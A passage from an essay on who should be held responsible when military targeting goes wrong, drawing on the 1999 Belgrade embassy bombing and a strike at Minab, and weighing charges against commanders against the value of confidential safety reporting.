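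A long chain of decisions makes it likely that no court will hold anyone responsible. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence staff had misidentified the building and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. The committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for a target someone else had given them, and that senior leaders should not face criminal charges over wrong information from another agency. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation. Each of these conclusions is defensible, but together they mean that no court held anyone responsible for the deaths, and the same could happen with Minab.

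The best case for holding commanders responsible is that they make their decisions earlier than operators do and with more time. A commander decides whether a crew is ready, whether its data link works well enough for the crew to operate alone, and how much authority the crew has to fire. He can learn of a fault from dozens of logs, while an operator sees one screen. A commander who may have to answer for a faulty display also has a reason to get it repaired or to order extra checks, whereas blaming an operator who did not choose the display will not improve it.

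The doctrine of command responsibility is of limited help here. It makes commanders liable for crimes they should have prevented or punished, but a subordinate's honest mistake is usually not a crime. Military law offers a more direct route. In the United States, an officer can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect, whether or not anyone below him committed an offence. Prosecutors could charge him with sending out a crew he should have known was unready, and they would not have to prove that he wanted to harm anyone.

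Commanders can become scapegoats too. Gettysburg's captain did not write the faulty software or decide how little time his ship would spend with its strike group. Responsibility ought to extend to the officers who made those choices, and to officials who accepted equipment with known defects. Heavy punishment could also lead crews to hide near misses, and the Senate committee's proposed register would depend on crews reporting them. Civil aviation reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones, and armed forces can do the same.

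An inquiry needs records of what the approver saw to tell a careless approval from a reasonable one based on false information. Investigators lacked such records after the loss of the F/A-18, and the Pentagon has not published any for Minab.
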